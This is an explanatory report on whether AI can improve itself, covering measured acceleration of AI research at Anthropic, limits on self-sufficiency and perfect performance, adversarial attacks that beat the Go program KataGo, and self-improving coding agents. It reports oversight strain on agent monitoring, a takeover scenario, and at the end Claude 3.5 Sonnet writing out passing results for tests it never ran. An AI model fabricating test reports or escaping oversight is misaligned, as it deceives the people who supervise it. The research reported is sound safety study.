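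Part of training a model is running existing code and making it faster. Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model without breaking its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The exercise leaves an unusual amount of room for improvement, so real training runs do not get 52 times faster. In another case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the one debugging setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would need two to three days to do the same.

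People now struggle most with review. Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than engineers can read it. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change before it can merge. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on its past code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the tool is useful, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them.

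Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees respond by building tools to monitor the agents, so people see only the work that software selects. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those go to a person.

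The last step is the decision to release the model, which people still make. This gives them less control over the loop than one might expect. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that a model can help build its successor from the day the company's staff get access to it, and the company may never release it. To stay in the loop, people would have to control internal use.

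They would also have to judge the risks of that use correctly. In a May review, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

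### The share of research that Claude leads

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. The first measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involvement. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

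Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least the level of collaboration between people and AI, but none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in the work, both copies may do so. The figures also depend on how Anthropic divided research into tasks. One decision about which model to train next can matter more than a hundred small chores, and people still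 make that sort of decision.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecast with approval. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is fast, but it is a rise in supervised work. The share of fully autonomous work was zero in August, so it has no trend to extend, and the tasks that reach level 4 last may be the hardest to move to level 5.

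### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A company can automate many tasks without improving its models any faster. METR sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team relied on unreleased models' scores and did not try the models.

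The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the test questions are. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR says most of them fit the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it is.

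When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Considering all the evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them.

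Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause of the acceleration. They guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. One employee told them that hiring was probably the biggest cause. If the 80 per cent estimate is right and Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

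Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR controlled its own conclusions, so this is no reason to dismiss them, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same difficulty across the industry, where nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from information that companies have chosen to release.

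The result also applies mainly to tasks whose answers a program can check. Salvaggio objects that developers train their models on exactly these tasks, so progress on them may not carry over to choosing problems or recognizing dead ends. Skills that a program can't check are getting harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of their METR update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

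One alternative is to count discoveries. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of new findings in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. This method doesn't require a company's cooperation or a benchmark, but the count depends on how much effort people and machines put into searching. The rate could therefore rise because searching became cheaper as well as because models became more capable.

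### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treats the polls as very loose evidence. In a controlled experiment in early 2025, software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought that AI was probably speeding developers up but could not say by how much, partly because lower pay had changed who took part. In a survey published in May, technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value from their work. METR (2026) suspects that even the smaller numbers are too high.

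*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows in two steps how a twelvefold gain for each researcher could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training computation. Suppose algorithms normally provide two thirds of the progress. To double the total while computation grows as before, the algorithmic part has to rise from 2/3 to 5/3, which is 2.5 times its old rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
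2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and the computing is fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour then has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.

Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the staff's reported figure, though it starts from METR's estimate that progress has doubled. The same two steps give a labour gain of only about 3 if they start from the figure of 1.4 for all developers.

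The split in the first step is also uncertain. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the company's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated. If algorithms provide 80 per cent of normal progress, labour must increase about fivefold to double the total, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

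Kaplan's account makes a software loop more plausible, since automated researchers can work on algorithms without waiting for a larger training run. They still need chips, and Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He also writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, because they are unsure how to make such systems safe.

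Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably reached what its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite view six weeks earlier. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) gives his estimate that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong. The shortfall he estimates is much larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues found when they compared a gain of 9 per cent per index point with a threshold of 15.

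Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data he had, and METR's estimate has since weakened that part of his case more than the rest. Progress can double and then stay at its new pace, and Anthropic's staff and computing power were both growing while METR measured it, so the measurement didn't test whether acceleration could sustain itself. Cotra herself says that AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold progress at the faster rate, and Naam similarly argues that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace. They disagree about whether that help will grow faster than ideas get harder to find, and one year of faster progress can't settle the question.

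### Chips, power and repair

If AI took over every step from choosing problems to reviewing results, it would still run on chips that people make, in buildings that people maintain, with electricity from power stations that people operate. Anthropic lists the pace of chip production and grid expansion among the things that could stall progress even if the software kept improving.

A 2014 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argued that a computer can design better hardware but cannot build it, so self-improvement would reach a ceiling unless people helped or the AI had robots that could gather raw materials and make machines. The computer would also wear out. People do help, which makes the ceiling less of an obstacle. Companies buy chips with the money that AI earns or attracts, and pay workers to install them. This arrangement can support fast growth for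 a long time, but the AI is not fully managing itself. If the workers left, the system would run only until enough of its parts had failed.

Chipmaking is especially hard for AI to take over. The machines that print the finest patterns on leading chips come from a single Dutch company, ASML, and each contains around 100,000 parts. Other firms make those parts using machines that also need parts. An AI that ran a chip factory perfectly would still depend on all of these suppliers until it could run them too.

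### The last 1 per cent

Engineers at a NASA summer study in 1980 worked on a version of this problem when they designed a factory that could build copies of itself on the Moon. NASA published the results in 1982 as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. In the design, rockets deliver a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Its robots dig up lunar soil, extract metals and other materials, cast and machine them into parts, and assemble the parts into more robots and more factory, all under a canopy of solar cells. The seed was meant to reproduce itself in about a year.

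The study defined closure as the extent to which such a system can supply its own needs. For parts, this is the share of its own components that the factory can make. The study divided this into three questions: whether the factory can make every kind of part it contains, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. Adding a machine to make a missing part may not raise closure, because the new machine has parts that also need to be made.

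The designers thought the factory could make roughly 90% or more of what it needed. It might have to import the rest, which they called "vitamins". These were mainly light, intricate items such as computer chips and precision bearings. The share a factory makes itself, called closure, looks high when measured by weight, even if the imports are essential. A robot arm may weigh half a tonne, but it can't move without a few grams of chips.

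Suppose a factory makes 99 per cent of its parts by weight and imports the other 1 per cent. It weighs 100 tonnes and could double its weight every year if it had enough parts, but the supplier can deliver at most 10 tonnes a year. In the first year the factory adds 100 tonnes, which takes 1 tonne of imports. In the next three years it needs 2, 4 and 8 tonnes of imports. In the fifth year it would need 16 but can get only 10, enough for 1,000 tonnes of new factory. After that it can never add more than 1,000 tonnes a year, however large it becomes.

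| End of year | Weight with every part made on site (tonnes) | Weight with 1 per cent imported (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 7,600 |
| 20 | about 105 million | 17,600 |

For four years the two factories are indistinguishable. Then the second factory's growth changes from exponential to linear. If the supplier increased its deliveries by 5 per cent a year, the factory would eventually grow at 5 per cent a year too. Saving the unused deliveries from the early years would postpone the limit by only about a year. Raising closure to 99.9 per cent would let the same imports support ten times as much new factory, but a factory that doubles every year would reach the new limit only three years later.

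Repair makes the limit stricter. If a twentieth of its parts wear out every year, a 20,000-tonne factory has to replace 1,000 tonnes a year. A hundredth of that, or 10 tonnes, has to come from outside. Repairs then use up the entire outside supply, and the factory stops growing. If deliveries ended, it would start to shrink.

A factory can avoid depending on outside chipmakers by switching to larger, slower chips that it can make itself, as long as they are good enough to run the robots. The same trade might work for an AI system, especially if better software had cut the computing it needed. Self-sufficiency therefore requires a complete set of parts, including the tools that make the tools, but not the best chips that people can make today. The first complete set could perform much worse than the supply chain it replaced.

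### When machines could supply themselves

Forecasts of physical self-sufficiency are much more speculative than forecasts of automated research, because they have no figure comparable to the 26 per cent to extrapolate from. Anthropic expects that capable robots might quickly follow recursive self-improvement, with costs falling as they spread, but says that self-improving AI would not by itself immediately change industrial production.

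*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives one of the earliest dates. In the darker of its two endings, robots do enough of the economy's physical work by 2030 for AI to dispense with people. Mowshowitz thinks AI research is actually accelerating several months ahead of the scenario. That is weak evidence that the robots will also arrive early, because they depend on factories and mines as well as software.

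In their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and eventually much smaller machines do the building. They think fully automated factories using today's physical technology might be able to reproduce themselves about once a year. The NASA designers had the same doubling time in mind, and both estimates apply only once closure is complete or imports are plentiful.

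Even at that pace, the date depends on how much of the economy AI would need. About 3.6 billion people work today. If one million robots could each replace one worker, and their number doubled every year, they would take about 12 years to match the whole workforce. If AI could keep itself running with the equivalent of 1 per cent of the workforce, five years would be nearly enough. Nobody has shown how small that share could be, and it would have to include the people who make the specialised parts that today's factories import from one another.

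## What perfect performance could mean and what limits it

A system that managed itself could still do much of its work badly, and whether it could approach perfection depends on the task. In tic-tac-toe, a child can learn a strategy that never loses, and no amount of intelligence can improve on it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe would have no intelligence explosion, however fast its players thought. Most tasks have no such settled solution. Calling a system perfect in general requires a single standard that covers every task, and Hutter has proposed one.

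### The best agent on average

Hutter's standard, which he introduced in 2000, is an imaginary agent with the name AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It does not know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to the simpler ones. AIXI is the policy π (a rule for what to do after any possible history) that makes this sum as large as possible:

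Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

The sum runs over all computable environments ν. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces ν, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of policy π in ν, with later rewards usually counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Hutter and Shane Legg proposed the sum, Υ, as a measure of intelligence, and AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

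AIXI chooses an action by working through every possible future. The formula in *Quantum AIXI* (2025) alternates between averaging over everything the agent might observe next and picking the best action in each case, until the end of the agent's life. Each new observation also shifts weight towards the environments that made it likely.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent has a higher average reward than AIXI under these weights, although other agents can earn more in particular environments. Even the best average is below 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. An agent that starts out knowing a lot about Earth could beat AIXI there. Bill Hibbard remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car driven by AIXI. Genewein and colleagues answer that a fair comparison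 would give AIXI the same training data, and that AIXI would then win if the range of tasks was broad enough.

No computer can run AIXI. Finding K(ν) means finding the shortest of infinitely many candidate programs, some of which run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell which ones will stop. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter show that no program that keeps revising its guess about AIXI's next action is guaranteed to settle on the right one. A program can be guaranteed to settle on the right actions for an agent whose expected reward is within a small margin of AIXI's. But there is no general way to tell when such a program has made its last revision, so a system using this method could not confirm that it had come within that margin.

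### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so theorists fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer whose instructions serve as that language. The choice matters little for pure prediction. A program of fixed length can translate one machine's language into another's, so switching machines changes the total number of wrong predictions by at most a constant.

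*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves, with a three-step construction, that no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts.

1. Pick any behaviour that a program can produce, such as doing nothing.
2. Define an environment that works normally while the agent does nothing, but pays zero reward forever once it does anything else.
3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets nearly all the weight.

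On this machine AIXI does nothing, unless doing nothing promises almost no reward. Everything it then observes fits the punishing environment as well as the normal one, so the weights never shift and AIXI never learns that it would not have been punished for acting. The same method can make AIXI follow a rule that correctly predicts only one digit in three in a string of zeros and ones, even when it earns a reward for each correct prediction and random guessing would get half right.

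The measure of intelligence depends on the universal Turing machine used to define it. If that machine is suitably altered, doing nothing scores very nearly as high as any behaviour can. An AIXI built on an altered machine can also score almost as low as any agent can when its intelligence is measured using the ordinary machine.

Hutter had also shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, even bad ones, because for any policy some computable environment rewards exactly the choices it makes and punishes all others.

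Leike and Hutter accept that these reference machines are contrived, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. One idea is to allow only machines that can imitate an ordinary one with a short translation program. But if the agent abandons the chosen behaviour only when that behaviour's expected reward is less than a thousandth of the maximum, the altered machine needs just 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's optimality depends on the choice of machine.

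AIXI gets stuck because it explores too little. One remedy in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random, favouring more likely ones, and acts on it for a while. But an agent that tries everything may enter a trap it cannot leave, where it counts as optimal because nothing better is available. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites a proof that no deterministic policy, meaning one without randomness, can guarantee in every computable environment that the gap between its result and the best possible one will eventually stay within a quarter of the maximum reward.

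So even in theory, "perfect in general" has no meaning until someone decides how much each kind of task counts. AI developers make a similar decision when they choose what to train and test a model on. A model that approached perfection under one developer's weighting of tasks could be mediocre under another's.

### Whether intelligence has a maximum

For any given reference machine, no agent can score higher on Υ than AIXI. Hutter writes that, at face value, this limit would make an intelligence explosion impossible. He uses the example of chess, where a perfect strategy exists but is too large to compute. If a program's skill rises towards a maximum of 1, passing through 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the same progress looks like an explosion on the scale 1/(1 − skill), where those values become 10, 100 and 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program at 0.999 plays only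 slightly better than one at 0.99.

Hutter gives two reasons why a maximum might not matter much. First, tiny differences near the top could still decide who wins, as split seconds do in a race. Second, nobody knows how close people are to the maximum, and if they are far below it, the climb could look like an explosion to them even though it had an end. He doubts that people are already close to the top but says he cannot rule it out.

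### What the known limits rule out

Under the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s, every method does equally well on average if all possible problems are equally likely. Suppose a program has seen a thousand ones in a row. If all continuations are equally likely, the next digit is a zero half the time, so predicting zero is as good as predicting one. No method can therefore be best without assuming something about the world. But patterns in the real world tend to continue, so the theorems don't prevent one system from beating every person at everything people care about. AIXI avoids the theorems by giving simple environments more weight, which is why the choice of weights has such large effects.

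Computability and computational complexity limit what a system can work out, even when it has all the facts. No program can solve every case of some problems, such as Turing's halting problem. Other problems are solvable but slow. A standard example is finding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations, and each additional variable doubles the number. If a program has to try them all, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

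Many computer scientists believed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the worst-case time for solving such problems grows exponentially, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by one of its AI systems that the hypothesis is false, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The result does not provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, and it does not settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve. But it shows that some supposed limits on AI are only conjectures, which AI itself may overturn. Turing's limit will stay because it is a theorem. Limits on solving time also usually apply to exact answers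 in the worst case, whereas a delivery company, for example, wants a short route and has little use for a proof that no shorter one exists.

Chaos limits prediction because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so even much better measurement extends a forecast only a little. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by about 20 days, since an error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. In the real atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so the gain would be smaller still. Ord lists chaotic systems, and situations that depend on what other agents decide, among those that even an optimal reasoner might be unable to predict. Such a reasoner could still predict averages, such as that next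 summer will be warmer than next winter. It could also often manage without a forecast by correcting for disturbances as they happen, as a pilot does with gusts of wind.

Noise also limits performance. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and each toss is independent, the best possible predictor always says heads and is wrong 30 per cent of the time on average. A perfect score over many tosses would suggest that the answers had leaked. How much noise is irreducible depends on what the system can observe. If two patients with different diseases have identical X-rays, better reasoning about the X-rays cannot distinguish them, but adding a blood test could raise the limit on accuracy. In standard quantum physics, however, no measurement would let a system predict exactly when a particular radioactive atom will decay.

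The physics of computation would allow machines to compute far more than the brain does. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough for nearly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at that minimum. Estimates that Hutter cites put the brain's computing capacity at 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, a machine at Landauer's limit could perform more than 600 times as many operations as the brain on the same power, and it could also use more than 20 watts.

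The speed of light is a tighter constraint for very large systems. A signal takes about 70 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth, during which a 3-gigahertz chip completes about 200 million cycles. A planet-wide system could therefore divide its work but could not coordinate every step. Genewein and colleagues add that experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough must run in real time, so a faster mind would still have to wait for the result of a drug trial.

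As far as anyone can tell, all of these limits are far above human ability. Yampolskiy argues that they may be too distant ever to affect how fast machines appear to improve. Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. Nothing known in mathematics or physics rules out such a system. Genewein and colleagues also warn that the limits are of little use for judging whether particular feats are possible. For example, nobody can deduce from Landauer's principle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

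### Solved checkers and superhuman Go

Unlike most activities, checkers has a proven result for perfect play. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2007 that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A program that follows their solution from the opening position never loses, because the proof covers every reply its opponent could make.

Even this is perfection in a particular sense, because a player who never loses does not necessarily win the most games against weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can gain an advantage over a player who chooses at random, but that player wins only a third of the games against someone who always picks rock. A perfect player can also lose from a bad enough starting position.

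Go is far too large to solve this way. Hutter suggests that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player. Go programs instead become strong by playing millions of games against themselves. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, plays far better than any person, but simple tricks defeat it.

Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. In the most effective attack, the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The adversary won 72 per cent of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Amateurs can easily learn to defend against the attack.

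Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, added ring positions to the program's training games and cut the original adversary's win rate to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using 8 per cent as much computing as the repaired program had needed, and its win rate rose back to 92 per cent. For the second repair, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The resulting program lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained on, but new versions of the ring attack still beat it. For the third, they used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, and that program also lost to ring attacks.

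| KataGo version | Attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, extra training positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, extra training positions | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more training positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
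| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The repairs did make attacks less reliable, especially when KataGo searched more deeply, and later versions may well resist them better than the May 2024 network, the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested. The adversaries also needed a great many practice games against a copy of their target, which an ordinary opponent would not get. But robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because the rules are fixed, an opponent has only a limited number of moves, and the programs already play far above human level.

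Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this flaw. A program that trains only against itself may rarely see the positions that an unfamiliar opponent would steer it into. Its average results can then improve for years while the flaw remains, so a rising win rate is weak evidence that a system is approaching perfect play.

### Easy questions, every time

Language models have similar gaps in much simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on each question six times and calculated two scores. The first is the usual one, the chance of a right answer on a single try. The second is the chance that a model gets all four variants in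 a family right four times each, or 16 right answers out of 16.

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try and averaged 86 per cent on the stricter test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both, with 97.8 and 92.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind it on a single try but 29 points behind on the stricter test. A job with thousands of steps would be even more demanding.

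GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes cluster on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. It therefore gets 16 right in a row much more often than the 70 per cent or so of the time that its single-try score would predict if its mistakes were random. Extra tries also hardly help, since the probability of at least one right answer in four tries was 97.9 per cent, almost the same as for one try. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter test came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

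Different models often fail on the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, while the other three variants caused few errors. Nearly three quarters of all wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image, and longer reasoning did little to fix them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was set to reason for longer, its strict score rose from 55 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and symbolic questions but only from 67 to 70 per cent on visual ones.

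The test was designed to put models at a disadvantage, since it included only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual volunteers with pen and paper answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, and Kelly and colleagues attributed all of the misses to human error. The best models are therefore probably more accurate on a single try than one person working alone, but nobody tested whether people could give 16 right answers in a row.

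The models are also improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra failed the stricter test on 16.6 per cent of families, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 7.6 per cent. Claude Fable's failure rate fell from about 50 to 26 per cent between versions 5.1 and 5.2. At that pace some model may soon get everything right. The next step, as with KataGo, would be to test it on questions written by someone who has studied its mistakes.

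## How a self-improving system judges its own work

Kelly and colleagues could grade models on easy questions because they already had the right answers. A self-improving system also needs a way to test whether a new version is better than the old one. The test has to be quite accurate, because most changes to a working system make it worse. Suppose one change in ten helps, the other nine do harm, and all the effects are equally large. With a test that is right about 80 per cent of changes, the system will accept 8 helpful changes and 18 harmful ones out of every 100, so it will get worse. A faster loop will make it worse sooner. Under these assumptions, the test has to be right more than 90 per cent of the time for the system to improve.

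A self-improving system can judge its work with an external check, such as a proof checker or a stopwatch, whose result doesn't depend on the system's own assessment. It can also rely on its own assessment. Some systems train on their own output, which may involve no judgement.

### Scores that people write

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses external checks to search for better programs. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*:

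1. It picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Language models read these programs and their scores and propose an edit to the code.
3. The evaluation function runs the edited program, often on easy tests first so that weak candidates drop out early.
4. Promising programs go into the database with their scores. The database keeps a varied collection, because the ancestors of the best solution may not look like the best solutions themselves.

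AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one for complex numbers that takes 48, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Such methods are hard to find but easy to check by expanding the formulas and seeing whether they give the right product. On more than 50 problems in mathematics, the system matched the best known construction about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent.

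It also sped up a piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini models had proposed the edits, so this is a small case of AI speeding up its own development. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1 per cent.

Novikov and colleagues made this code easier to check by limiting what AlphaEvolve could change. It could choose how to divide a large multiplication into blocks but could not change the multiplication itself, so a bad choice would waste time without producing a wrong answer. In another task, where it could rewrite more of the code, automatic tests compared the new version with the old one on random inputs. Those tests alone could have missed a rare error, but human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

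The method doesn't work for tasks that need experiments by hand, because no program can score the candidates. Even in mathematics, the user usually provides the evaluation function, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

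### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a similar search to improve the agent that does the searching. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming problems.

The system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files, and the code connecting them. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent first attempts 10 problems, and the more promising agents then attempt up to 200.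 Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The first agent solved 20 per cent of the problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would not have produced that agent.

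There is good evidence that the agents got better at improving themselves. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications, progress soon tapered off. The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

But the language model never changed, and people wrote the rules for choosing parents and picked the test. The loop also depends on agents getting better at modifying themselves as they get better at the test. This is plausible when the test is programming, because modifying the agent is a programming task. It would be much less plausible if the test were translation or chess.

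In a separate experiment, the agents had to stop making false reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out passing results for tests it had never run. To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code record every real use of a tool with special markers. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. The score ran from 0 to 2.

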